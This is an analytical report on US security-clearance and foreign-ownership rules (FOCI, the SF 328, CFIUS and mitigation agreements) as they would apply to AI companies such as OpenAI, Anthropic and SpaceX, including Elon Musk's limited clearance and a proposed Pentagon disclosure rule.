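The fifth clearance has the largest effect because the cleared directors can then meet and decide as the board. If the company gave the fourth and fifth clearances to its other two non-executives with US citizenship, five cleared directors could approve a classified contract with no trust director present.

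The trust would have two of the five votes in a classified session, or 40%, compared with a third on the full board. The executives and the chair could still outvote its two directors. Clearing all seven citizens would reduce the trust's share of the cleared votes to two in seven. The trust's third director would be excluded in every version because he is not a US citizen.

The company can't choose freely from this table, because it would have to persuade DCSA that the additional directors need classified information for their duties. The general duty to supervise managers may not be enough to show this.

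### Elon Musk and SpaceX's most secret programmes

Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive and controlling shareholder, could not see some of the company's most secret work. In December 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that SpaceX's lawyers had advised senior executives not to seek a higher clearance for him, in a passage quoted by Political Wire's *Why Elon Musk Doesn’t Have Top Security Clearance* (2024). That headline is misleading, because Musk did have a Top Secret clearance. He obtained it in 2022 after a process that took several years, according to Fox Business' *Why Elon Musk doesn't have access to all of SpaceX's top secret work*, which summarizes the Journal's report.

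Musk lacked the extra authorisations for sensitive compartmented information, which about 400 SpaceX employees had, and for special access programmes, which fewer had. He could not enter the facilities where those employees did classified work on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite business for national security customers. He also could not learn certain details about the spy satellites that SpaceX rockets carried, according to The Daily Beast.

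According to Jalopnik's *Elon Musk Isn't Allowed To Know About SpaceX's Spy Satellites*, the lawyers began to study the question after the Journal reported in June 2023 that Musk had used ketamine. An application would have prompted questions about his drug use and his contacts with foreign officials. The lawyers and executives concluded that the government might refuse it, or even withdraw the clearance he already had. SpaceX might then have had to separate him more strictly from its classified work, or obtain a waiver to continue that work with him as chief executive.

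A company can therefore have a good reason not to request more access for its leader. As long as nobody applied, Musk's Top Secret clearance was enough for his position, and the secret programmes went on without him. If an application had been refused, there would have been an official finding about the person with the most power over the contractor, which the government could hardly have ignored.

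It is unclear from the press reports how this fits the duty to remain fully informed. If Musk was SpaceX's senior management official, he could not have been fully informed about work in buildings he was not allowed to enter. Another officer may have had that role, and DCSA accepts more than one senior management official in rare circumstances. The authorities in charge of the special programmes may also have made their own arrangements, since DCSA does not oversee all such programmes.

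They also don't describe how SpaceX ran the programmes from day to day, but the rules allow employees with the right access to take instructions from the contracting agency, work in closed facilities and report to a senior officer who also has access. The controlling shareholder can then see and approve the programme's total cost, staffing and launch dates, if these are unclassified, without learning what the satellites do. The agency must trust that he will not use his control over money and jobs to interfere with work he can't see.

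The Council of Institutional Investors' June 2026 letter to SpaceX, *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering*, addresses Elon Musk as chief executive, chief technical officer and chairman of the board. According to SpaceX's share-offering prospectus, the *S-1/A*, he can elect a majority of the directors as long as he holds most of the votes in one class of shares, and the rest as long as he holds most of the combined votes. Washington Technology's *SpaceX's biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (May 2026) argued from the company's filing that his outside entanglements could threaten its government business.

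The Pentagon now also allows SpaceX's AI models on classified systems. If the company's AI work includes programmes from which Musk is shut out, he can dismiss the employees who know how the government uses the models but can't check what they tell him. Excluding a chief executive in this way is not the norm in the industry. The Journal's sources said the chief executives of Boeing, Lockheed Martin and their joint launch venture all had authorisation for sensitive compartmented information.

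## Judging whether foreign investors put a company under foreign influence

A company that applies for a facility clearance must also declare its foreign owners, lenders and business partners. The government uses the declaration to judge whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). A company is under FOCI if a foreign interest's power over it could expose classified information or harm classified work. Foreign interests include foreign governments, companies organised abroad and people who are not US citizens or nationals.

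### The legal test

Under section 117.11 of NISPOM, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), FOCI exists if a foreign interest could control decisions about how the company is run, and if that power could expose classified information to unauthorised people or damage the company's work on a classified contract. The foreign interest need not have used this power, and may hold it indirectly, for example through a US fund it controls. The power can come from shares, a contract or the ability to influence the choice of a single director.

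An investor can meet the test without gaining access to classified information. Suppose a foreign fund owns 4% of an AI company, and its investment agreement lets it veto the annual budget for computing power. The fund could use that veto to deny a classified project the computing power it needs, which could harm the company's performance of the contract.

The rule's test for foreign influence is badly drafted. It first describes power held by any foreign interest, but then refers only to a "foreign government" exercising that power, so read literally it might not cover a private foreign investor. A company with such an investor should not count on that literal reading. The parallel directive to the agencies, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, uses "foreign interest" in both places, and under NISPOM itself, government ownership is only one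 of the factors to consider.

The rule sets no percentage of shares at which FOCI begins, because the effect of a stake depends on the rights attached to it and on who holds the rest. A foreign fund with 20% of the votes cannot outvote a founder who has 51%, but it might be able to choose most of the board if the other shareholders are thousands of small investors who seldom vote. A fund with no votes may have a contractual right to block the dismissal of the chief executive.

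Under section 117.9 of the Code of Federal Regulations, FOCI bars a clearance only if it exists "to such a degree" that, in the agency's judgement, clearing the company would be inconsistent with the national interest. A company can therefore have foreign shareholders, or even be under FOCI, and still get a clearance once it has dealt with the risk.

### The nine questions on the SF 328

A company declares its foreign ties on the SF 328. The General Services Administration lists the February 2026 revision as current in *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026). Jones reports in *FOCI and the SF-328*, an article for a recruitment site, that this revision has nine questions. The table follows the previous edition, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025), which has the same percentages that Jones gives.

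| Question | When the company must answer yes |
|---|---|
| 1. Ownership | Foreign persons own 5% or more of any class of shares, or of the capital committed to the company |
| 2. Holdings abroad | The company owns 10% or more of a foreign business |
| 3. Directors and managers | A foreign person sits on the board or holds a management position |
| 4. Power | A foreign person can control who becomes or remains a director or manager, or can direct any of the company's decisions |
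| 5. Contracts | The company has any contract, side letter or other arrangement with a foreign person |
| 6. Debt | The company has any debt or other obligation to a foreign person |
| 7. Income | In the last fiscal year, 5% or more of revenue or net income came from one foreign person, or 15% or more from all foreign persons together |
| 8. Outside roles | Someone in a management position, which includes directors, also works for, advises or represents a foreign person |
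| 9. Anything else | Other facts suggest that a foreign person could gain access to government information or harm government contracts |

Question 1 applies the same 5% threshold to voting and non-voting shares. If a company issues a small class of non-voting shares and a foreign fund buys 5% of that class, the company must answer yes, even if the fund owns only 0.1% of the whole company. The company must also identify investors from the same country, or from affiliated entities, whose stakes add up to 5%. Any entity that a foreign person controls is itself a foreign person, even if it is a fund incorporated in Delaware.

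The example company must answer yes to question 3 even before any foreign investor arrives, because two of its nine directors are not US citizens. A board observer attends meetings without a vote and is not a member of the board, but if an agreement gives a foreign fund the right to send one, the company must declare that agreement under question 5. If the agreement also lets the fund block decisions, the company should answer yes to question 4 too, even if the fund has never used that power.

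Almost any AI company that sells its models abroad will have to answer yes to question 5. It must make reasonable efforts to know its business relationships, but it doesn't have to ask every customer's nationality. It can summarise its foreign contracts by country if there are many of them, they are unrelated to defence or nuclear work, and they are worth less than 5% of its gross income. It must still identify every supplier of foreign-derived products or services used in its government contracts, which would probably include a foreign firm that writes training examples for a government version of a model.

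Debt matters because AI companies borrow to build data centres. A loan from a US bank counts as foreign debt if a foreign person owns or controls the bank. If the lender can convert the loan into shares, the company must state what percentage the lender would then own.

The income thresholds are easy to calculate, but a company with no foreign shareholders can still meet them. A company with revenue of $1 billion must answer yes to question 7 if one foreign customer pays it $50 million or all its foreign customers together pay it $150 million.

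A company official signs the form, and knowingly making a false statement on it is a crime. The completed form is controlled information, and the government can refuse to release it under the Freedom of Information Act, so outsiders usually have to infer a company's answers from what it has published.

### How the government weighs the answers

If a company answers yes, DCSA judges whether it is under FOCI, how much risk this creates and what would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. A yes answer does not by itself disqualify the company. Section 117.11(b) lists eight factors for DCSA to consider together.

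DCSA looks at the foreign investor's country, including any record of espionage against US government or economic targets and any agreements with the United States on protecting shared secrets. It also checks whether a foreign government owns or controls any part of the company. It reviews the company's record of obeying US laws and contracts and of keeping technology from people not authorised to have it. DCSA is more cautious when the information involved is more sensitive. It also considers the source, nature and extent of the foreign influence, including every parent company in the ownership chain, and anything else that shows a foreign interest could control or influence the company.

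The rule assigns no weights to these factors, so a company cannot calculate the result in advance. Suppose two AI companies each have one foreign investor with 10% of the votes. The first company's investor is a private fund from a country with a security agreement, and the second's is a fund owned by a government with a record of stealing technology. DCSA could clear the first company easily and refuse the second. The government's record would still count against the second company even if the fund's managers had behaved well.

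The next table applies the test to the three stages of foreign investment in the example company. The likely findings are inferences from the rule, and DCSA could decide otherwise.

| Foreign stake | Questions the stake turns to yes | Likely finding |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign fund with 6% of the votes and no board seat | 1 and 5 | Possibly not under FOCI, unless the investment agreement gives the fund extra rights |
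| Same fund with 20% of the votes and the right to name one director | 1, 4 and 5 | Probably under FOCI, because the fund can put someone on the board |
| Foreign company with 55% of the votes | 1, 4 and 5 | Under FOCI, because the owner can choose most of the board |

The answer to Question 5 is yes at every stage because a foreign investor's share purchase agreement is itself an agreement with a foreign person. If DCSA requires mitigation, the mitigation arrangement becomes stricter as the investor's power grows.

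### What happens while a company is under FOCI

A new applicant that DCSA finds to be under FOCI is ineligible for access to classified information until effective protective measures are in place. Jones points out that the company can start clearing its employees in the meantime.

The rule is more lenient towards a company that already has a clearance. The company may keep its clearance while it negotiates protective measures in good faith, as long as there is no sign that classified information is at risk. DCSA can still invalidate the clearance during the talks if it thinks the circumstances require this, and will do so if the company cannot or will not agree to acceptable measures. Invalidation stops the company from receiving new classified contracts or material until it corrects the problem. If no measures could remove the risk, DCSA revokes the clearance.

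A cleared company must notify DCSA when it begins negotiating a merger with, or a takeover by, a foreign interest. The notice must name the possible investor and include a plan for dealing with the foreign influence, so the board has to consider that plan before it knows whether the deal will happen.

An AI company that wants both foreign capital and classified work therefore has a reason to get its clearance first. If the investment comes later, the company may be able to continue its classified work during the talks, whereas it cannot start that work if the investment comes first. The advantage is limited, because DCSA must still accept the new investor's role.

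In exceptional circumstances, DCSA can give a company under FOCI a limited clearance without mitigation, if the contracting agency confirms that access is essential.

### The separate review of foreign investments

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), an interagency group chaired by the Treasury Department, also reviews foreign investors. It examines individual transactions for their effect on national security, whether or not the US business has a clearance. DCSA's FOCI review covers the whole company, including contracts and debts that involve no purchase of shares, and continues for as long as the company is cleared.

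CFIUS defines control much as NISPOM defines FOCI, as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it. Examples in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control* section show that a smaller stake can give control when a larger one does not. A foreign fund that buys 7% of the voting shares and the right to terminate significant contracts controls the business. An investor with 13% and one of seven board seats does not, if its only other rights are standard protections for minority shareholders. An investor with 20% that has irrevocably agreed to remain passive also lacks control, even if it keeps two of those protections.

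CFIUS can also review some investments that do not give the investor control. The *Covered investment* section of the Code of Federal Regulations includes an example in which a foreign company gains the right to nominate one director of a US business whose subsidiary makes a critical technology. CFIUS has jurisdiction over that investment.

A company can still be under FOCI after CFIUS approves a deal. The investor with 13% and a board seat does not control the company under CFIUS rules, but the company would still have to answer yes to question 4 on the SF 328 because the investor can appoint a director, and that right could put the company under FOCI. When a deal needs both reviews, they run in parallel on different timetables. If DCSA and the company cannot agree on a FOCI plan, DCSA may recommend that CFIUS open a full investigation of the deal.

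### Foreign shareholders of the main AI companies

OpenAI has the clearest reason to answer yes to question 1. SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, said it held about 11% of the company when it completed a large investment in December 2025. Later funding rounds may have changed that stake, but it would have to fall by more than half to drop below the threshold. MGX, a state-backed technology investor from Abu Dhabi, joined OpenAI's October 2024 funding round.

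SoftBank's shares alone do not let it choose directors, because OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the operating company's board. But SoftBank could have influence through business ties. It has a joint venture with OpenAI in Japan, and both SoftBank and MGX agreed to fund Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. OpenAI would have to declare these arrangements under question 5, and probably the joint venture under question 2 as well. DCSA would want to know whether either investor could delay or withhold computing power that OpenAI needs for classified work.

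Anthropic has several foreign state investors. GIC, which invests Singapore's foreign reserves, led Anthropic's funding round in February and co-led the next one in May (GIC, 2026). Other significant investors in the May round included MGX and Temasek, another Singaporean state investor (GIC, 2026). Their roles in these rounds don't show what percentage of Anthropic each investor owns. But because GIC and Temasek are from the same country, Anthropic would have to identify both if their combined stakes reached 5%, even if neither reached it alone.

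Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, shows why even a large foreign stake would carry little voting power. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust alone elects a majority of the directors. Ordinary investors hold Class A shares, which carry one vote each. A foreign fund that owned 10% of the Class A shares would therefore have about 5% of the general votes and no vote on the directors the trust elects. Anthropic would still have to declare the stake, because question 1 concerns the percentage owned of any class of shares.

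If one of Anthropic's seven co-founders were not a US citizen, Anthropic would have to consider whether that person's share in the founders' company gave them the kind of power that question 4 covers. The answer would depend on how the founders vote within their company.

Anthropic's two largest business partners, Amazon and Google, are US companies, so they don't count as foreign investors. Anthropic's filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7% after the share offering, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Their shares generally carry no votes, but question 1 would still apply if a foreign company held the same kind of stake.

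Anthropic's employees still held clearances in March 2026, so the government must by then have decided that the company was under no foreign influence, or that any such influence was acceptable or adequately mitigated. This inference from the rule does not cover investors who came later. Anthropic would have to submit a new form if those investors significantly changed its earlier answers.

When SpaceX bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, it took on xAI's foreign investors. A month earlier, xAI had named Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and MGX among the investors in its latest funding round. Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, said it had invested $3 billion in xAI and that its holding had become SpaceX shares. According to press reports, the merger valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion. At those values, a 5% stake in xAI would have become 1% of the combined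 company, and Humain's stake about a quarter of one percent. These investors may therefore fall below the threshold in question 1, unless they hold other SpaceX shares or come from the same country as investors who do. They also could not outvote Musk, who can elect most of the board.

| Company | Known foreign investors | Question 1 | Other answers likely to be yes | Facts DCSA would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
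| OpenAI | SoftBank, MGX | Yes | 2 and 5 | Current stakes, and any rights over computing power or major decisions |
| Anthropic | GIC, Temasek, MGX | Depends on their stakes | 5 | Stakes by class and country, side letters and any observer rights |
| SpaceX | Qatar's sovereign fund, MGX, Humain | Depends on their total SpaceX holdings | 5 | Total stakes, and any special rights that survived the merger |

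The answers in the table are inferences from the form and the companies' public dealings. None of them shows that a company is under FOCI, because that depends on the investors' rights and the other factors DCSA weighs.

A stock-market listing makes some of a company's ownership easier to see. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Securities law requires listed companies to disclose who owns more than 5% of any voting class. The requirement does not cover non-voting classes, such as the shares Amazon and Google hold in Anthropic, so a reader of the public filings could miss a foreign stake that belongs on the SF 328. A listing also lets a foreign fund buy more than 5% without negotiating with the company, which must then update its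 SF 328.

### The proposal to cover unclassified contracts

An AI company that supplies a model through a cleared partner may not need a facility clearance, and would then also avoid a FOCI review. On 7 May, the Pentagon proposed to change this (Federal Register, 2026). The proposed rule, based on a law Congress passed for the 2020 fiscal year, would apply to contractors and subcontractors at any level with a Pentagon contract worth more than $5 million, even if the work involves no classified information.

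These companies would have to submit the SF 328 and contact details for their foreign beneficial owners, meaning the people or entities who really control the shares. A company would have to report a new owner within three business days if the change in ownership might put it under FOCI. If DCSA then told the company that its ownership posed a risk, the company would have ten business days to begin a plan of action.

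The proposed test for companies without clearances is broader than the one for classified work. It would cover foreign power over a company that might put "sensitive data, systems, or processes" at risk, or foreign influence that could harm the company's ability to perform the contract. But the procedure would be easier on bidders. Cooley's *DoD Targets Foreign Ownership Disclosure in Proposed DFARS Rule* (2026) notes that a company under FOCI could apparently still win a contract if it agreed to put protective measures in place within 90 days. An applicant for a facility clearance must have them in place before it gets access to classified information.

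The Pentagon estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies. It started with the 3,774 companies that win such contracts in an average year, excluding purely commercial purchases, and assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each winner. Those assumptions give 7,548 bidders and 18,870 subcontractors, or 26,418 companies in all. The published total equals 3,774 times two times five, which is more than the assumptions support. The calculation also does not account for subcontractors that work for several companies, so the total is rough. Even so, it is far above the roughly 1,200 companies a year that DCSA had found eligible in the facility clearance process, according to Bloomberg Law's *DOD Tightens Oversight on Foreign Investments, Helps Contractors* (2025).

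The treatment of commercial products matters most to AI companies, because many sell the Pentagon much the same models they sell to everyone else. The rule would exempt commercial products and services unless a senior official decides that a particular contract creates a national security risk because of sensitive data, systems or processes. A chatbot that helps staff draft routine letters might remain exempt, but the same software could plausibly lose the exemption if it were used to read unclassified but sensitive maintenance records for military aircraft.

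The Pentagon has not said which official would decide whether the exemption applies. The law firm Wiley objected in *DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* that the proposal also lacks criteria for the decision and a procedure for announcing it. An AI company could therefore prepare a bid assuming it is exempt, then learn that it must disclose its investors first. Law360's *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders* reports that lawyers and procurement groups raised similar concerns about the exemption and warned that the rule could delay purchases.

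The burden would fall heavily on companies new to the system. The Pentagon expects 57 percent of the affected companies to be small businesses. Squire Patton Boggs' *Defense Contractors Must Disclose Thy Owner* warns of friction for these firms and for commercial suppliers that have never been through a DCSA review. The Pentagon estimates that checking disclosures for completeness would cost bidders $168,534 a year, but that excludes any protective measures, which could cost far more.

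The proposed rule would also add to DCSA's workload. Covington's *Proposed Rule Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) says that the agency has been adding staff, but that whether it can handle the influx is an open question. If reviews fall behind, they could delay ordinary purchases, because contracting officers could not award a covered contract until DCSA's system lists the company as "eligible".

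The Pentagon justifies the rule by arguing that foreign adversaries have used ownership and influence over companies outside the clearance system to obtain sensitive technology. An AI developer may never hold a classified document, but a foreign investor with power over its models could still affect every military office that uses them.

The Pentagon had received 36 comments when the comment period closed on 6 July 2026. The new clauses will bind contractors only if the Pentagon adopts them in a final rule. A company preparing a bid should check the rule's current status under DFARS Case 2021-D011, because its board may have to assemble the SF 328 and the supporting investor agreements before the bid is due.

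## Choosing an arrangement that separates the foreign owner

When DCSA finds that a company is under FOCI, the company has to propose a way to limit the foreign owner's power. The NISPOM rule in the Code of Federal Regulations describes five instruments for share ownership. From mildest to strictest, they are a board resolution, a security control agreement, a special security agreement, a proxy agreement and a voting trust.

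The stricter arrangements add new people to the board. An inside director represents the foreign owner. An outside director is a cleared US citizen who has no earlier ties to the company or the owner and needs the government's approval. An officer director is an executive who sits on the board, such as the chief executive. Proxy holders and voting trustees are cleared US citizens who sit on the board and also cast the foreign owner's votes.

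| Arrangement | When it applies | Board | What the owner can decide | What the owner can know | Classified work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Minority owner that cannot elect a director and has no right to a seat | No change | How to vote its shares | What other shareholders know | No added limit |
| Security control agreement | Minority owner with a right to a seat | At least one outside director beside the inside directors | How to vote its shares, with a voice on the board | Business information, but nothing classified or export-controlled without authorisation | No added limit |
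| Special security agreement | Owner with effective control | More outside than inside directors, plus cleared officer directors | Business matters, through a minority of the board | The same | Special permission needed for the most sensitive categories |
| Proxy agreement | Owner with effective control | At least three proxy holders and no inside directors | A few matters such as mergers and dissolution | Mainly financial reports | No added limit |
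| Voting trust | Owner with effective control | Three voting trustees | The same few matters | Mainly financial reports | No added limit |

### How DCSA and the company settle on one

Once DCSA notifies a company that it needs a plan, the company has 30 calendar days to submit one. DCSA then has 30 days to respond. The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014), the manual DCSA follows on foreign ownership, sets these deadlines. Agencies with contracts at stake normally get 30 days to object. A company that disagrees with DCSA can appeal to DCSA's director within 30 days.

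The manual warns that its descriptions of the instruments are not fixed thresholds, and DCSA can reject a plan that appears to fit. For example, DCSA could ask for a special security agreement if a minority investor has effective control because the other shares are spread among many holders.

DCSA may also refuse a clearance if nobody can establish who is behind a foreign stake of 5% or more, for example because a hedge fund will not name its investors. An AI company that raises money from large funds should get those names before it signs the investment agreement.

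Foreign influence that does not come from shares can have a simpler remedy. The company might rewrite a loan, reduce its foreign income or move the classified work into a separate unit. If a foreign landlord could cut off a data centre, a contract that removes this power might be enough.

### Arrangements for minority owners

A board resolution suits a passive investor. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, a web page that explains the instruments, gives the example of a British national who owns 10% of the voting stock and cannot appoint a director. In the resolution, the board names the shareholder, describes the shares and acknowledges the company's security duties. It also certifies that the shareholder does not need classified information, will not have it and can be kept from it. The directive to agencies in the Code of Federal Regulations adds a promise that the company will not put the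 shareholder's representatives in positions where they could influence classified contracts.

The board must confirm every year that the resolution still works, and the company must give copies to all directors and other key management personnel. The board may also have to pass a separate exclusion resolution.

*DCSA Foreign Ownership, Control or Influence Update* (Kitzman, 2023) also lists a "special board resolution" for minority investors whose influence comes from business operations. Such a resolution might suit an investor that is also a large customer.

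A company usually needs a security control agreement when a foreign owner has the right to a seat on its board. DCSA's example is a Danish corporation that owns 25% of a company's voting stock and can appoint someone to its board. Under the agreement, the company needs at least one outside director, and DCSA can require more. The company must also set up a government security committee, a permanent board committee that oversees the protection of classified information. But it can compete for any classified work, including Top Secret contracts, because US interests still control it.

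A board seat may therefore create more obligations for the company than the shares do, and the company should know this before it offers one as a courtesy. Suppose a foreign fund offers to buy 15% of an AI company and asks for a board seat. If the fund drops that request and has too few votes to elect a director, a board resolution may be enough. Otherwise the company has to find an outside director, create the committee and report to DCSA every year.

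### The special security agreement

A special security agreement is for a foreign owner that effectively owns or controls the company and wants to keep a say in running it. The owner's inside directors can take part in business decisions, but they cannot be a majority of the board, even if the owner holds all the shares.

Outside directors must outnumber inside directors. DCSA's usual layout is three outside directors, one or two cleared officer directors and one or two inside directors. DCSA can require outside directors to make up a majority of the whole board if the classified work is sensitive enough. The owner can still argue for a new product or a smaller budget, but it needs votes from directors it does not control.

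The agreement limits access to proscribed information, which covers Top Secret, special access, intelligence-source, communications-security and nuclear-weapons information. Ordinary Secret work involves none of these, but some work on Secret networks does, because communications-security information includes classified encryption keys. An AI company that runs its own connection to such a network may therefore need proscribed information for a Secret contract, but it might not need it if its engineers work at the agency's terminals.

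### Who can be an outside director or proxy holder

Outside directors, proxy holders and voting trustees must be US citizens who live in the United States and hold clearances at the level of the facility clearance. When first appointed, they must be "completely disinterested individuals" with no prior involvement with the company, its affiliates or the foreign owner. Serving under a mitigation agreement at the company does not itself count as prior involvement, so an outside director can be reappointed. DCSA can also consider how many other boards they sit on and how long they have served on them.

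The company cannot give the title to an independent director it already has. That director may fail the test even without a financial tie to management, because sitting on the board counts as involvement with the company. A safety researcher who once did paid evaluations of the company's models would probably fail too. The rule excludes many of the people who know most about the company's technology.

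A body such as the example company's safety trust could suggest a newcomer. The listed qualifications don't rule out a candidate because the trust proposed her, but DCSA would still have to approve her.

### What the owner gives up under a proxy agreement

Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner keeps its shares but gives proxy holders the right to vote them. DCSA's *Proxy Agreement*, a published template for a wholly owned company, lets the proxy holders vote the shares "as if they were the absolute owners", including on the election of directors and changes to the charter. They may not take instructions from the owner, and must report to DCSA any improper attempt to influence them.

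The owner picks the first three proxy holders, subject to DCSA's approval, but cannot suggest candidates after that. When a seat becomes vacant, the remaining proxy holders nominate a successor, whom the owner can veto without giving a reason. If the owner vetoes three candidates in a row, the third can still take office with DCSA's approval, unless the owner appeals to DCSA with reasonable cause.

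The owner cannot dismiss a proxy holder just because it thinks the proxy holder is running the company badly. It must show gross negligence or wilful misconduct, or persuade DCSA that the proxy holder has broken the agreement. DCSA can treat a failure to protect the owner's legitimate economic interests as a breach.

NISPOM allows the agreement to reserve five matters for the owner's approval:

- selling the company's assets or a substantial part of them
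- pledging or mortgaging assets or shares
- mergers and reorganisations
- dissolving the company
- filing for bankruptcy

Under an exception in the template, proxy holders can pledge assets without the owner's consent when they borrow to raise working capital or pay for capital improvements. At an AI company, they could presumably mortgage one data centre to build another.

Besides a veto, the template gives the owner the stronger power to initiate reserved actions. If the owner requests one in writing, the proxy holders must consult the owner to make sure the action complies with US law, then take the steps needed to approve it. A foreign parent that objects to how the military uses its subsidiary's model cannot cancel the contract, but it can ask for the subsidiary to be sold or dissolved. It can also sell its own shares if it tells DCSA before signing the sales agreement.

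Otherwise the owner is little more than a beneficiary. It receives dividends, financial data and an audit report from which the proxy holders have removed restricted information, and it can send written questions about the accounts. It meets the proxy holders once a year, or more often if they all agree or if the agenda is limited to the reserved matters. DCSA must approve the agenda first.

Before the agreement takes effect, the company must also satisfy the Pentagon that it is financially self-reliant and does not depend on the owner's other businesses. This could be the hardest condition for an AI subsidiary to meet. A subsidiary that rents all its computing power from its parent, or only adapts models that its parent trains, would struggle to show that it is independent.

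### Why owners rarely choose a voting trust

A voting trust works almost the same way, except that the foreign owner transfers legal title in the company to the voting trustees. The company can do the same classified work under either arrangement, so the owner gets no obvious benefit from giving up title as well as votes.

The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program* (2014) counted 16 contractors with special security agreements in 2011, nine with proxy agreements, five with security control agreements and none with voting trusts. This interim rule, which has since been replaced, has the same name as the manual. It used the counts to estimate that year's spending on background checks, so they may cover only new cases.

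A controlling owner therefore usually chooses between a special security agreement and a proxy agreement. An owner that wants to combine the subsidiary's research with its own will prefer the special security agreement. If the company's main business is Top Secret work, a proxy agreement avoids the need for the permission described next. A proxy agreement may also suit an owner that mainly wants dividends.

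DCSA's standard agreements run for five years. Under the proxy template, the agreement then continues for 30 days at a time until a new one replaces it. The owner cannot end the agreement alone, but can ask DCSA to end it and must explain why.

### Permission to use proscribed information

A company under a special security agreement normally needs a national interest determination before it can access proscribed information. This is a finding that this access is consistent with US national security. The determination does not allow the foreign owner, or anyone who is not a US citizen, to see the information.

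Under the current rules, the security agency makes the determination, and for most companies that is DCSA. The contracting agency has to justify the company's access and describe the information involved. The Department of Defense manual and DCSA's web page are older and misleadingly assign the determination to the contracting agency.

For three categories, DCSA must also obtain another agency's agreement:

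| Information | Agency that must agree |
|---|---|
| Intelligence sources and methods | Office of the Director of National Intelligence |
| Nuclear-weapons information | Department of Energy |
| Communications security | National Security Agency |

Each of these agencies has 30 days to answer after it receives DCSA's request. An agency that needs more information must say so within the 30 days and agree on a timetable. After that, it only has to send an update every 30 days until it decides. The first 30 days also start only after DCSA has made its own determination, for which the directive sets no deadline, so an AI company cannot safely promise a customer that its engineers will have access in a month.

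A refusal blocks only the category that the refusing agency controls. If the National Security Agency refuses but the Director of National Intelligence consents, the company can work with intelligence sources but not with communications-security information. DCSA must then decide whether the reason for the refusal calls for a stricter arrangement or affects the rest of the clearance. If DCSA itself cannot make a favourable determination, it must consider other instruments or reassess the company's eligibility.

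An approval can cover one contract, a whole programme or all future access to a category. The company does not need a new approval from the other agencies when it renews a contract on the same terms. But DCSA must review the position if the foreign ownership changes materially or the company's security record falls below satisfactory.

GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1996) found that the Pentagon had authorised this access for 12 of the 33 companies then operating under special security agreements. The report does not show how many of the other 21 had requested it.

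### The exemption for close allies

From 1 October 2020, Congress removed the requirement for US subsidiaries whose parent companies are in the "national technology and industrial base", a legal term for the United States and a few close allies. Mondaq's *Defense Authorization Bill Repeals NID Requirement* listed the allies in 2018 as Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, and reported that they had found the requirement particularly frustrating. Congress has since added New Zealand.

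Every parent in the chain, not only the one at the top, must be in one of these countries, according to the notes to the United States Code's *Award of certain contracts to entities controlled by a foreign government*. If a British company owns a US AI developer through a holding company in Luxembourg, the developer loses the exemption. Moving the shares to a British holding company might restore it.

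The exemption removes only the need for a national interest determination. An exempt company still needs a special security agreement, outside directors and a government security committee. Japan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, home to several large investors in US AI companies, are not on the list.

### Companies that a foreign government controls

The limits are stricter when the foreign owner is a government. They date from 1992, when Thomson-CSF, a French defence electronics company, tried to buy the missile business of LTV, a bankrupt US steel and aerospace group. The French government owned nearly 60% of Thomson, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LTV Unit Sale Unacceptable, Pentagon Says*. A congressman who had read a classified assessment said the Defense Intelligence Agency considered the deal riskier than any of the 200 others it had examined.

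The Congressional Research Service (1992) described two options. LTV's missile division could have an entirely American board, with Thomson holding only a financial stake, or Thomson could seek board seats under a special security agreement. Thomson chose the second. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that Thomson proposed a board with two of its own directors and a committee of US directors to review defence technology and exports. The committee was to include a retired army general and a former head of LTV's aerospace business, who would not meet today's test for an outside director.

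GAO's *Defense Industrial Security* (1992) could not determine how much influence the French government actually had over Thomson. GAO thought that Thomson might operate as a purely commercial company, but the government had some legal power over its strategic direction. In early July the committee that reviews foreign investments voted to recommend that the President reject the sale, according to Time's *C'est Non!*, and Thomson did not get the business.

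Congress passed the present limit that October. If a contract requires proscribed information, the Pentagon may not award it to a company that a foreign government effectively owns or controls. The same rule applies to the Department of Energy's national security contracts. Either department's Secretary can waive the ban if a contract is essential to national security. A separate waiver, for cleaning up polluted government sites, requires notice to Congress and a 45-day wait.

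Under a special security agreement, a company controlled by a foreign government needs the waiver as well as any required national interest determination. A proxy agreement or voting trust can remove both requirements, because under the current directive either one can effectively negate the foreign government's control. Either arrangement would give the company something close to the all-American board that Thomson did not choose.

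For AI companies, the law matters most when a sovereign fund invests. A fund with 60% of the votes almost certainly controls the company, but a fund with a small stake probably does not, so the ban would not apply. For stakes in between, the Secretary decides whether the fund has effective control, and a company cannot settle the question by citing the fund's commercial record.

### Working without any of the five

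A company that cannot or will not accept mitigation may still get the limited clearance for companies under FOCI if the contracting agency accepts the risk of leaving the foreign influence in place.

Normally the United States must also have an industrial security agreement with the owner's country. Key management personnel other than the facility security officer may then be citizens of that country, if its government gives security assurances for them. The US arm of a foreign AI company could therefore keep a foreign chief executive while working on one classified contract. Without such an agreement, DCSA can grant the clearance only in extraordinary circumstances and for a compelling need.

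A foreign government can also sponsor a US subsidiary to work with that government's secrets. For example, the British defence ministry could hire the US subsidiary of a British AI developer without asking the subsidiary to change its board.

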